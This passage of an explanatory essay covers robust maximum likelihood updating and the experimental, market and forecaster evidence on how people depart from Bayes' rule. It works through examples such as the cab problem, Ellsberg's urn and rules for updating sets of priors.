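# Robust maximum likelihood updating: explaining non-Bayesian belief revision by multiple priors or misspecified models

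## What does Bayes' rule require, and what counts as a departure from it?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising probabilities when new information arrives. Most economic models assume that people follow it, and many philosophers and statisticians regard it as the standard of rational belief revision. Since the 1960s, psychologists, and later economists, have run experiments in which people depart from it, often in the same direction.

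Robust maximum likelihood updating (RML) is a recent attempt to explain why people depart from Bayes' rule. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, proposed that people may hold several candidate priors at once and use new information to select among them. Rival explanations suppose that people follow Bayes' rule but apply it to a different model of the world from the researcher's. Both kinds of explanation can predict the same answer to a single question, so telling them apart requires being clear about what Bayes' rule demands.

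### The rule and the cab problem

The *prior* is the probability that a person gives to each possible state of the world before the information comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of receiving that information in each state. The *posterior* is the probability of each state afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior of a state = (prior of the state × likelihood in that state) ÷ total probability of the information

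The total in the denominator is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the states. With only two states in play, dividing one posterior by the other cancels that total and leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in the early 1970s illustrates Bayes' rule. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night. The city's cabs are 85% Blue and 15% Green. A witness reports that the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness names each color correctly about 80% of the time in such light. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

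Imagine 100 such accidents. Green cabs cause 15 of them, and the witness correctly reports Green in 12. Blue cabs cause the other 85, and the witness mistakenly reports Green in 17. That makes 29 reports of Green, of which 12 are right, so the probability that the cab was Green given the report is 12/29, or about 0.41. In odds form, multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives posterior odds of 12 to 17.

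The usual answer is 80%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, counted 147 people who had answered essentially this question across three studies, and 80% was both the median and the most common answer. In the sample that Bar-Hillel describes in detail, 36% of people answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. The witness is right 80% of the time averaged over both kinds of report, which makes 80% a tempting answer for this one. But because Blue cabs are so common, the witness's reports of Blue are right about 96% of the time (68 in 71) and the reports of Green only 41% of the time.

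The 41% figure rests on the assumption that Green cabs are no more accident-prone than Blue ones. Someone who thought Green drivers were reckless enough to make the two colors equally likely to have caused the accident would start from even odds, multiply by 4, and reach 80% without breaking Bayes' rule.

### Two things a Bayesian always does

*Dynamic consistency* means that after an event occurs, a person carries out the plan they preferred for that event beforehand. Suppose someone must choose between two tickets before the witness speaks. Both are worthless if the witness reports Blue. If the witness reports Green, the first ticket pays $100 if the cab is Green, and the second pays $100 if it is Blue. The first pays with probability 0.12 and the second with probability 0.17, so the second is the better choice.

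For a Bayesian, the second ticket is still the better choice after the witness reports Green, because the first now has a 12/29 chance of winning and the second has a 17/29 chance. A person who picks the second ticket and then becomes 80% sure of Green will want to swap and would pay a small fee to do so. By their own earlier valuation, they would be trading a ticket worth $17 for one worth $12.

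*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) reviews the standard result that people who maximize expected utility are dynamically consistent exactly when their posteriors follow from Bayes' rule applied to their own view of how signals arise. Before a signal arrives, a person's ranking of tickets that pay only after that signal depends on the joint probability of each state and the signal. After it arrives, the ranking depends on the posterior. The two rankings agree for every pair of tickets only if the posterior is the joint probability rescaled to add up to one, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The result does not require the person's view of the signals to be correct.

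The *expected-posterior property* concerns beliefs instead of plans. A Bayesian's possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability the person assigns to reaching it, average to the prior. In the cab problem, the witness will report Green with probability 0.29 and Blue with probability 0.71. The posterior probability that the cab is Green is 0.12/0.29 after a Green report and 0.03/0.71 after a Blue report. The weighted average is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, the original share of Green cabs.

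Someone who starts at 15% and relies only on the witness moves to 80% after a report of Green and 20% after a report of Blue. With the same weights, the average is about 37%, so this person can expect to become more confident before hearing the witness. Different beliefs about how often the witness reports each color would not bring the average down to 15%, because both posteriors are above it. Someone who starts at 50% expects the two reports equally often, so the average posterior is 50%, the same as the prior. The property relates the average posterior to the person's own prior, which may differ from the one given in the question.

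### Measuring the size of a departure

Researchers need a way to say how far, and in which direction, an answer strays. The usual tool goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, who tested the psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates (the background frequencies that supply the prior) and confirmed it for subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. The tool puts an exponent on each ingredient of Bayes' rule:

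posterior ∝ prior^a × likelihood^b

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; one rescales the results to add up to one. The exponent *a* is the prior weight and *b* is the evidence weight, and Bayes' rule is the case where both equal 1. Taking logarithms of the odds form turns the rule into a straight line:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

A researcher who collects answers to many problems can therefore estimate the two weights by ordinary regression.

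A prior weight below 1 is *base-rate neglect*. An evidence weight below 1 is *underinference*, meaning that a person moves less in response to a signal than Bayes' rule prescribes, and an evidence weight above 1 is *overinference*. These are the labels in Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a long review of the experimental evidence. (One sentence of Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, attaches underinference to the prior's exponent and base-rate neglect to the likelihood's. That is a slip, since the note's own later results treat a low exponent on the likelihood as underweighting the evidence.)

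Applied to the cab problem, the power rule gives these answers:

| Prior weight a | Evidence weight b | Probability that the cab was Green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 (Bayes' rule) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 (prior ignored) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

In the last row, someone gives both the base rate and the evidence half their proper weight and still lands close to the Bayesian answer, because the two errors push the answer in opposite directions. A nearly Bayesian answer therefore doesn't prove that someone followed Bayes' rule. The row also shows that base-rate neglect and underinference are compatible, since the same person can do both. Benjamin corrects some of the literature on this point.

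An experimenter can isolate the weight on the evidence by making the two states equally likely at the outset, because the prior odds are then 1 and their exponent has no effect. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave an example in 1968. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. The correct probability that it is the mostly red urn is 97%, but intuitive answers run around 70% or 80%. An answer of 70% corresponds to an evidence weight of one quarter, and 80% to about 0.41.

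These weights describe people's answers but do not explain them. Benjamin does not treat them as fixed traits of a person, because they vary with features of the problem. A departure from Bayes' rule is also not always a mistake. Strzalecki points out that some statisticians recommend an evidence weight below 1 to protect against having the wrong model.

### Ambiguity and the ball that is not green

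The cab problem supplies every probability, a situation economists call *risk*. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have such complete information, and *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic example of what can then go wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. (Ellsberg's were black and yellow; Suleymanov changed the colors.) The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds.

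Ellsberg found that people very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green". No single set of probabilities can account for both choices. The first implies that red is likelier than blue, and the second implies the opposite, since green is included in both bets. Ellsberg asked colleagues informally and did not run a controlled experiment, but many of them stood by their choices after seeing the conflict, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate.

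*Ambiguity* means that the available information does not fix a single probability for an event. It falls short of complete ignorance, because anyone facing the urn can at least rule out that all the balls are red. Some people are *ambiguity-neutral*, meaning that they choose as if they had a single prior even when the probabilities are ambiguous. For example, a person who is indifferent among bets on red, blue and green behaves as if each color had probability one third.

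The experimenter then draws a ball and announces that it is not green. Suleymanov bases the case for RML on whether this person should still be indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on blue.

One argument for yes is that the two bets pay the same amount, nothing, if the ball is green, so ruling green out gives no reason to rank them differently. This principle is called dynamic consistency. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because it raises both chances of winning from one third to one half.

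The other line of thought is that the announcement is evidence about the urn's contents. The chance of drawing a ball that isn't green is only one third if the urn has no blue balls, but rises to certainty if it has no green ones. So the announcement suggests that there are more blue balls than green, and if there are more than 30 blue balls, they also outnumber the red ones. On this view, blue is now the better bet.

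Learning that the ball is not green is evidence that the urn holds more blue balls, but a Bayesian has already taken this into account. Suppose someone considers every number of blue balls from 0 to 60 equally likely. Learning that the ball is not green raises the expected number of blue balls from 30 to about 35. If the experimenter put the ball back and drew again, blue would be a better bet than red, at about 39% against 33%. But the probability that the first ball is blue is still exactly one half. The same holds for any weights on the possible urns that initially left the person indifferent between red and blue. The second argument therefore applies only to someone who does not assign weights to the possible urns.

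### Several priors, or one wrong model

Such a person holds a *set of priors*: a collection of probability distributions with no weights attached to its members. For the urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red one third and splits the remaining two thirds between blue and green. In Suleymanov's terms these are the *plausible priors*, the ones the person cannot rule out, and the even split is the *benchmark prior*, the initial best guess. After "not green", the person turns to the plausible prior that made the announcement most probable, which is the one with no green balls. Blue then has probability two thirds and red one third. (How the rule works in general, and which other rules exist for sets of priors, are larger questions.)

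Someone with a single prior who applies Bayes' rule correctly can reach the same answer. Suppose they give each color a probability of one third but misunderstand how the experimenter chooses what to announce. They think the experimenter always announces "not green" when the ball is blue, but when it is red announces "not green" half the time and "not blue" the other half. The joint probability of the color and the announcement "not green" is then 1/3 for blue and 1/6 for red, so the posterior probability of blue is again two thirds. If the experimenter reports only whether the ball is green, this person has a *misspecified model*, a set of candidate processes that does not contain the one generating the data.

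Both explanations make use of a measure of how far apart two distributions are, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For distributions q and p over the same states it is

D(q‖p) = sum over states of q(s) × log[q(s)/p(s)]

The divergence equals zero only when q and p are identical, and it is infinite when p rules out something that q allows. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the true cab shares (15% and 85%) to an even split is 0.27, while the divergence from the even split to the true shares is 0.34. The first figure is how much lower the log-likelihood is, on average for each cab observed at random, under even shares than under the true shares. The divergence therefore ranks wrong models by how badly they fit. RML instead uses it to keep the revised belief as close as possible to the benchmark when several plausible priors fit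 the news equally well.

The two people at the urn differ in what they would have planned before the draw. If each had to choose in advance which bet to hold after the announcement "not green", the person with the misspecified model would pick blue and stick with it, as the theorem that Noor and Yang review implies. The person with several priors would be indifferent in advance and prefer blue only after hearing the announcement, which violates dynamic consistency. A researcher who records only the final answer of two thirds cannot tell which of them gave it.

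## How do people and institutions revise their beliefs?

Answers to many problems are more informative than an answer to one. Psychologists began collecting such answers in the early 1960s, when Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips compared intuitive judgments with Bayes' rule.

### Chips from a bag

Phillips and Edwards asked people to judge which of two bags a sample of poker chips came from, as in Edwards's two-urn example. In this "bookbag-and-poker-chip" design, the experimenter announces what each bag holds and how likely it is to be picked, so every question has a correct answer.

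If one bag holds 70% red chips and the other 30%, each red chip drawn multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The strength of the evidence therefore depends only on how many more red chips than blue have been drawn. Drawing two red chips out of two is exactly as informative as drawing 51 out of 100, though Benjamin remarks that most of us feel two out of two is much stronger evidence.

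Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers that used two bags with mirror-image contents. Where both bags were initially equally likely, regressing people's answers on the correct ones gave an evidence weight of 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. A person who should be 94% sure would report about 64% with a weight of 0.20 and about 74% with a weight of 0.38. The older literature calls this underreaction *conservatism*. It was much milder after a single chip, when the average weight was 0.70, or 0.86 in experiments that paid for accuracy.

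The evidence weight falls as the sample grows. Kahneman and Tversky found an extreme case in 1972. They described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third, and gave different groups of people samples of different sizes. The last column below is the evidence weight that the median answer implies.

| Cards marked a and b | Correct probability of the mostly-a deck | Median answer | Implied evidence weight |
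|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

People seem to have answered with the proportion of *a* cards in the sample, which was two thirds each time. Other experiments found some sensitivity to sample size, though too little. If a sample quadruples while its proportions stay the same, the log odds should also quadruple, but in Benjamin's pooled data they rise by a factor of about 1.8.

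One explanation is that people misjudge how samples vary. In 1968 Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked the same participants to judge which bag a sample came from and to predict how often each possible sample would occur. The predictions were about right for samples of three chips, too spread out for samples of five, and worse for samples of eight. Someone who expects large samples to differ greatly from the contents of the bag will not revise their beliefs much after seeing one, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly to those expectations.

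The evidence weight also falls as the bags become more different from each other. Griffin and Tversky gave people sets of draws in which, for example, ten out of twelve had come out the same way. When the two candidate rates were 60% and 25%, people underinferred, giving a median answer of 90% when the correct answer was 99.9%. When the rates were 60% and 50%, they overinferred, giving a median answer of 85% when the correct answer was 80%.

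People also underuse base rates. To estimate how much weight they give the prior, Benjamin used the equal-prior problems to predict how people would respond to each sample, then attributed the rest of their answer to the prior. The estimated weight was 0.60, and 0.43 in the paid experiments. Payment seems to have helped people use the evidence but not the prior, though the paid and unpaid experiments also differed in other ways. Of the bag experiments that deliberately varied the prior, five found that people underused it and two found that they overused it.

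Practice with feedback may not teach people Bayes' rule. In 1975 Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their underinference disappeared within about ten problems. When the experimenters switched to a problem that untrained people tend to get right, the trained participants overinferred, because they had learned to give more extreme answers.

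Averages also hide large differences between people. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated the weights separately for each participant. Overinference was the most common pattern, followed by base-rate neglect, and a few people revised their beliefs in the opposite direction to the signal. A theory in which everyone underinfers would therefore misdescribe many individuals, though this doesn't overturn the meta-analysis, whose 16 papers reported average or median answers.

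### One signal after another

Outside the laboratory, information usually arrives in pieces. A person might use the posterior from one piece as the prior for the next, or return to the original prior each time and reassess everything received so far. The two procedures give the same result for a Bayesian, but not for anyone whose weights differ from 1. Experiments show that the grouping of signals affects beliefs. Suzanne Shu and George Wu, for instance, found in 2003 that people who saw ten signals one at a time ended with different beliefs from people who saw the same ten in pairs or in fives. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people update on each batch as it arrives.

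Averaging over papers that made this assumption, Benjamin found an evidence weight of 0.53 and a prior weight of 0.88. The prior weight applies again at every update, and the prior by then includes all earlier signals, so each signal's influence shrinks as new ones arrive. After ten signals, the exponent is 0.53 on the latest and 0.53 × 0.88⁹, or about 0.17, on the first. Base-rate neglect therefore predicts that people will give recent signals too much weight relative to earlier ones, and several experiments have found this.

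Others have found that the earliest signals count for more than those in the middle. *Confirmation bias* would produce this pattern, because once people lean toward one bag, they read later chips as favoring it. The strength of the effect is hard to determine because the usual experiment compares a sequence that starts with mostly red chips to one that ends with them, which shows only whether early or late signals have more influence. Benjamin knew of no experiment designed to measure both influences.

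In several studies, a third to a half of participants did not change their belief after receiving a signal. One of these studies attributed all the underinference it found to these participants, but in the others the remaining participants also underinferred.

These results seem to conflict with the popular idea that people are overconfident. Overconfidence can mean several things, including being too certain and being too optimistic about oneself. Models of financial trading often assume that investors overrate the precision of their own information and therefore overinfer from it. Benjamin suggests a version closer to the laboratory evidence, in which investors underinfer from their own information but believe that everyone else's is even less precise. A related claim is that people update more on good news about themselves than on bad news. Psychologists have almost always found this,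 but economists' experiments have had mixed results.

### Weak signals and strong ones

Benjamin's conclusion that underinference is by far the dominant error depends on which signals experimenters chose to study. In every experiment he surveyed where people saw one draw from mirror-image bags, the draw pointed to the right bag at least 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) studied weaker signals in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*.

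They start from the idea that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs, but only roughly how far. Someone who knows their estimate is rough has reason to adjust it toward the strength of a typical signal. On average, this leads people to overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate the strength of strong ones.

To make this exact, they define the strength *S* of a signal as the size of its log likelihood ratio. In one version of the model, a person receives a noisy impression of *S* and applies Bayes' rule correctly to that impression. If strengths and errors both follow a log-normal distribution, the average perceived strength is

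perceived strength = k × S^β, with β between 0 and 1

where *k* is a constant and β is closer to 1 the more precise the impression. The person looks non-Bayesian to a researcher who knows the true strength, yet is Bayesian about what they perceive. The main prediction holds much more generally, for anyone whose final estimate falls somewhere between the noisy impression and the strength they expected beforehand.

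In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, which were equally likely, and gave the probability of each. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, numbers chosen to make the arithmetic awkward. The chance that the card pointed to the right deck ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%. The best-fitting values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which imply the following answers:

| Correct probability | Evidence weight | Predicted answer |
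|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.90 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 76% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

People overinferred from signals when the correct probability was below about 64% and underinferred when it was above. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. Almost everyone moved their beliefs in the right direction. As the table shows, overweighting a weak signal changes the answer by only a percentage point or so. The error is therefore easy to miss in a single judgment, but it matters when weak signals arrive all the time.

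Reluctance to say 50% does not seem to explain the results, since 96% of participants gave exactly 50% when the experimenters made the two decks identical. A second experiment with another 500 people also varied the prior, setting it at a half, a third or a quarter. It found the same pattern, with the switch at about 68%. Participants showed little base-rate neglect overall, with a prior weight of 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the method, and the neglect they did show came from the strong signals.

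The noisy-impression explanation also predicts a stronger effect among people with vaguer impressions. Consistent with this, the effect was larger among people whose answers were more erratic, among those with lower scores on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds, before people had practiced. It was also somewhat larger among people who said they were unsure of their answers, though that estimate is less precise.

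Because a card experiment resembles a mathematics exam, Augenblick and colleagues also recruited 500 basketball fans. Each fan learned the score, the time remaining and one team's current chance of winning an imaginary professional game, and then revised that chance as shots went in or missed. The researchers compared these revisions with those of a calculator built from past games. Fans gave a first-quarter basket, which is weak evidence of who will win, about 1.6 times its proper weight, and a fourth-quarter basket less than two thirds of its proper weight. They switched from overweighting baskets to underweighting them around the third quarter.

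### More states and different questions

All these experiments have two possible answers, this deck or that one. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, kept the bags of colored balls but varied the number of bags from 2 to 11. With two equally likely bags, they found the usual underreaction. Adding a third bag made most participants overreact, whatever the proportions of the balls, and the overreaction grew steadily up to 11 bags.

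Ba and colleagues' explanation has two stages. People cannot attend to every possibility, so they concentrate on the one that the signal brings to mind most readily. They then process the information imprecisely, which weakens their reaction. Suppose a stock has just risen, and it is equally likely beforehand to be a good stock, which rises 70% of the time, or a bad one, which rises 30% of the time. The chance that it is good is now 70%, so concentrating on that possibility distorts people's judgment only a little. If there are also three kinds of stock that rise 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and all five kinds are equally likely beforehand, the chance that this is the best kind is only 28%, and concentrating on it causes much more distortion. Ba and colleagues found that imprecise processing alone accounted for people's answers when there were two bags but did badly once there were three.

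They also found a pattern that looks like the opposite of confirmation bias. When one bag was more likely at the outset, people underreacted to signals that confirmed their expectations and overreacted to signals that contradicted them. Base-rate neglect may explain some of this. Suppose a draw points to the correct bag 70% of the time, and someone starts 80% sure of one bag, gives that prior a weight of 0.6 and uses the evidence correctly. A confirming draw raises their belief to 84% (Bayes' rule gives 90%), while a contrary draw lowers it to 50% (Bayes' rule gives 63%). If they also give the evidence half its proper weight, a confirming draw lowers their belief from 80% to 78%. Ba and colleagues' model also predicts that people will sometimes move the wrong way after a confirming signal.

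*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) generalizes the idea of limited attention. How much a signal should move someone depends on several features, such as how the bags differ and how many chips came out. A person starts from a strength that experience suggests and adjusts it only for the features they notice. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they neglect several, this pattern can break down, and they may overreact to both. The switch at 64% is therefore specific to one kind of card problem, and it would be a mistake to apply that number to other settings.

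The form of the question also affects how people revise their beliefs. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, described firms whose monthly stock price growth varied randomly around 100 if the firm was good and around 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good and, in a separate part of the experiment, forecast the next month's growth. The two answers should be the same number, because a firm with a 62% chance of being good has an expected growth of 62.

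Participants often reacted differently when asked about the firm than when asked for a forecast. They underreacted in 60% of their answers about the firm and overreacted in 25%. In their forecasts, they underreacted 43% of the time and overreacted 50% of the time. About a fifth of the forecasts were simply 100 after a good signal or 0 after a bad one, as if the signal had proved the firm good or bad. Another tenth repeated the growth figure participants had just seen. If growth has a standard deviation of 100 and the firm is initially equally likely to be good or bad, the forecast after a month with growth of 100 should be 62, so a forecast of 100 is a large overreaction.

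Reminding people of their own earlier answers about the firm made little difference. The gap closed only when Fan and colleagues explained that revenue goes up exactly when the firm is good, and then asked participants to predict whether it would go up. People then underreacted equally on both questions. Apparently they had not seen earlier that the forecast depended on their judgment about the firm.

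Theories that give people a single wrong model have trouble explaining this result. Someone who misunderstands how growth signals arise will misjudge the firm, but if they reason consistently, their forecast should contain the same misjudgment. The gap remained when participants forecast something unlike stock growth that depended entirely on whether the firm was good, which counts against the explanation that they push the forecast further because they expect growth to persist from month to month. Theories in which people hold several priors and use the signal to choose among them have the same difficulty, because the signal was the same for both questions.

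### Testing beliefs when nobody knows the right answer

No one can calculate the correct probability at each moment of a real game or stock market. In 2021 Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test of Bayesian updating that does not need this probability. A Bayesian whose beliefs keep moving must be learning something, so their uncertainty should fall by as much as their beliefs move.

Write *p* for today's belief that an event will happen and *q* for tomorrow's. The movement is (q − p)², and the uncertainty of a belief *p* is p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, the average of *q* is *p*; this is the expected-posterior property. The average movement is therefore the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q². Since *p* and the average of *q* cancel, this also comes to the average of q² minus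 p². On average, the two must be equal:

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

Suppose exactly one team scores in each period of a game, and both teams are equally likely to score. A team that leads by one score with two periods left has a 75% chance of winning. If it scores next, it has won; if not, its chance drops to 50%. The belief changes by 0.25 either way, so the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. Uncertainty starts at 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and ends at 0 or 0.25, for an average of 0.125, so it also falls by 0.0625. A belief that rises by three percentage points and then returns to where it started has a movement of 0.0018 and no reduction in uncertainty. An occasional round trip is consistent with Bayes' rule, but more round trips than the rule predicts over thousands of games are evidence against Bayesian updating.

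Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to bets on Betfair, a betting exchange where the price of a bet implies a probability. They had over 5 million transactions from about 260,000 games in five sports between 2006 and 2014. They divided each game into 24 periods and regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction. For a Bayesian, the line should pass through zero with a slope of 1. In all five sports it started above zero and had a slope below 1, ranging from 0.81 in basketball to 0.95 in hockey. Prices moved too much early in a game, when a score reveals little, and generally too little late in a game, when a score reveals a lot. In basketball the switch came near the end of the third quarter, about where it had for the fans in the experiment.

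Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed a similar pattern across 955 expiration dates between 1996 and 2018. An option pays according to the level of the index on a fixed date, so option prices imply probabilities for that level. A day's news is almost no help in predicting the index three months ahead, yet the implied probabilities moved back and forth every day. About ten trading days before expiration, movement fell below the reduction in uncertainty. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk, and both values are further from 1 than the slope for any of the sports.

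The test measures total reaction, so it can't show what caused it. As Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge, base-rate neglect also tends to produce too much movement, and a distorted way of expressing probabilities can produce too little. Prices may also reflect the most active traders' beliefs more than the typical trader's. The equality holds only for someone whose probabilities are right on average, so a trader can fail the test by applying Bayes' rule to a misspecified model.

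### What forecasters' revisions reveal

Economists who study professional forecasters have a simpler tool. A forecaster predicts next year's inflation in January and revises the prediction in April, and the outcome eventually reveals the error. The economist then fits the line

outcome − revised forecast = intercept + slope × (revised forecast − earlier forecast)

A positive slope means upward revisions tend to be followed by outcomes above the new forecast, so the revisions were too small. A negative slope means the revisions were too large. The slope is zero for a Bayesian forecaster with the right model, who already knows the size of the revision when making the forecast and would have used any information in it.

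Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced this approach and applied it to American and international forecasts by professionals and others. They found pervasive signs that forecasts incorporate information slowly. However, they studied averages across forecasters, which can adjust slowly even if every forecaster follows Bayes' rule, so their result does not necessarily show the underinference found in the bag experiments.

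For example, suppose inflation differs from its expected level by an amount with a variance of 1, and each forecaster observes this amount with a private error that also has a variance of 1. Under Bayes' rule, each forecaster moves halfway toward what they observe. If inflation is 2 points above its expected level, the private errors cancel across many forecasters and the average forecast rises by 1 point, leaving an error of 1 point. The slope is therefore 1 for the average forecast, which looks like severe underreaction, but zero for each individual. Every forecaster updated correctly, but the average forecast moved too little because no single forecaster could see that many independent observations agreed.

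Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) looked at individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* and found that they typically overreact, even though the consensus underreacts. Both happen in the example above if each forecaster goes 70% of the way toward what they see instead of half. The slope for individuals becomes −0.29, but the slope for the average forecast stays positive, at +0.43. To explain the overreaction, Bordalo and colleagues combine private information with a theory in which people overestimate the probability of whatever the latest news makes more likely.

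The finding has exceptions. Ba and colleagues point to later work in which forecasters underreacted when predicting short-term interest rates and inflation. They also cite a review of financial markets that concluded that company managers, like consumers and investors, tend to overreact. Stock prices, however, tend to keep drifting in the same direction after a company announces its earnings, as if investors had underreacted. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that an earnings announcement is strong news about the near future, the kind of news that participants in their experiments underweighted.

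The question people are asked may partly explain why professionals overreact when people in laboratories mostly underreact, since Fan and colleagues obtained more overreaction just by asking for a forecast. The setting may also contribute, since an economy has far more possible states than an experiment with two bags. A 2025 version of the paper by Bastianello and Imas treats forecasting and inference as versions of one problem, in which the duration of a shock and the forecast horizon serve as signal strength.

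### Forecasters who are still learning

All these tests of forecasts assume that the forecaster knows the process that generates the data. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, argue that professional forecasters don't know this process, and that this is enough to explain why their forecasts are biased and their errors predictable. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the cause is slow or noisy information, because professional forecasters pay attention constantly and know the data precisely.

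What forecasters cannot know precisely is how the economy behaves over decades. Forty years of data contain few long swings, so a Bayesian learns about them slowly. Imagine a forecaster who thinks that an interest rate fluctuates around a fixed long-run average, with a standard deviation of 4 points from year to year. The forecaster's best guess for that average is 8%, give or take 2 points, and the true figure is 4%. If the rate comes in at 4% each year, Bayes' rule gives these forecasts:

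| Years of data | Forecast | Revision | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | n/a | −4.0 |
| 1 | 7.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 6.7% | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −0.4 | −2.3 |

The forecaster made the best use of the information available at the time, but the forecasts are too high every year, and larger downward revisions come with larger errors in the same direction. An economist looking back at this record would find bias and a positive slope, and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster underreacts. If the true average had been 8%, the revisions would have been responses to noise, the forecasts would have drifted back afterward, and the slope would have been negative. The slope is zero when averaged over all the long-run averages that the forecaster considered possible, weighted by their prior probabilities, but the economist's record reflects only one of them.

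Farmer and colleagues show that this kind of learning can reproduce all the prominent anomalies in aggregate forecasts. They show this for professional forecasts of interest rates from 1980 to 2019 and for the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 2019. The budget office is an institution that publishes one official forecast, so the cancellation of private errors across forecasters does not readily explain its anomalies.

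The sluggishness of consensus forecasts is therefore poor evidence against Bayes' rule, since private information, learning or both could produce it in Bayesian forecasters. The overreaction of individual forecasters is stronger evidence, because the result by Farmer and colleagues concerns aggregate anomalies. It is not conclusive, however. As the interest-rate example shows, a learner can also produce a negative slope in a particular period, and hundreds of forecasters who lived through the same decades do not provide hundreds of independent tests. Learning would be a less plausible explanation if the overreaction appeared across many unrelated variables and periods.

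The objection barely affects the laboratory findings. In the bag and card experiments, participants have nothing to learn about the process because the experimenter tells them the contents of every bag and deck. Underinference from strong signals, overinference from weak ones, base-rate neglect and the gap between inferences and forecasts all appear under those conditions. The objection applies slightly more to the basketball experiment because fans had to judge the value of a basket from experience.

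The sports bets are the strongest evidence from markets. Bettors had hundreds of thousands of games to learn from, the rules hardly changed, and the same pattern appeared in five sports. The option prices come from a single period, and the 955 contracts overlapped heavily. Traders who were still learning how the index behaves may also have caused some of the excess movement in those prices.

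## How can a whole set of priors be updated?

Bayes' rule revises one prior at a time. Someone with several priors must also decide whether to drop any of them in response to news. Economists and statisticians have proposed various rules for doing this, mostly for people who dislike ambiguity.

### Judging a bet by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the standard theory of such people in 1989, under the name *maxmin expected utility*. The person works out the expected payoff of an option under every prior in the set *C* and values the option at the lowest result:

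value of an option = minimum over p in C of [sum over states of p(s) × payoff in s]

(Payoffs are utilities in the general theory, but dollars will do here.)

For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every prior that gives red one third and blue anything from zero to two thirds. A $100 bet on red is worth about $33 under every prior. The same bet on blue is worth nothing, because there may be no blue balls. A bet on "blue or green" is worth $67, but a bet on "red or green" is worth only $33, because there may be no green balls. The theory therefore predicts both choices that Ellsberg found, which no single prior can explain together.

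It also predicts that people will like to hedge. A bet on blue or on green is worth nothing alone, but a ticket that pays $50 on either color has an expected payoff of $33 whatever the urn contains. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms is that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

### Four rules and one announcement

The experimenter draws a ball and announces that it is not green. A prior that gives blue probability *b* gave this announcement probability 1/3 + b, so Bayes' rule turns it into

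posterior probability of blue = b ÷ (1/3 + b)

The rules differ over which priors a person should put through this formula.

Under *full Bayesian updating*, the person updates every prior and discards none. Blue then has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

Under *maximum likelihood updating*, the person keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. The prior with no green balls gave the announcement probability 1, so the person keeps only that prior, and the probability of blue is exactly 2/3.

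*Threshold updating* is less drastic. The person keeps every prior whose probability for the event is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability any prior assigns to it. With a fraction of 0.8, *b* must be at least 7/15, and the updated probability of blue ranges from 7/12 to 2/3.

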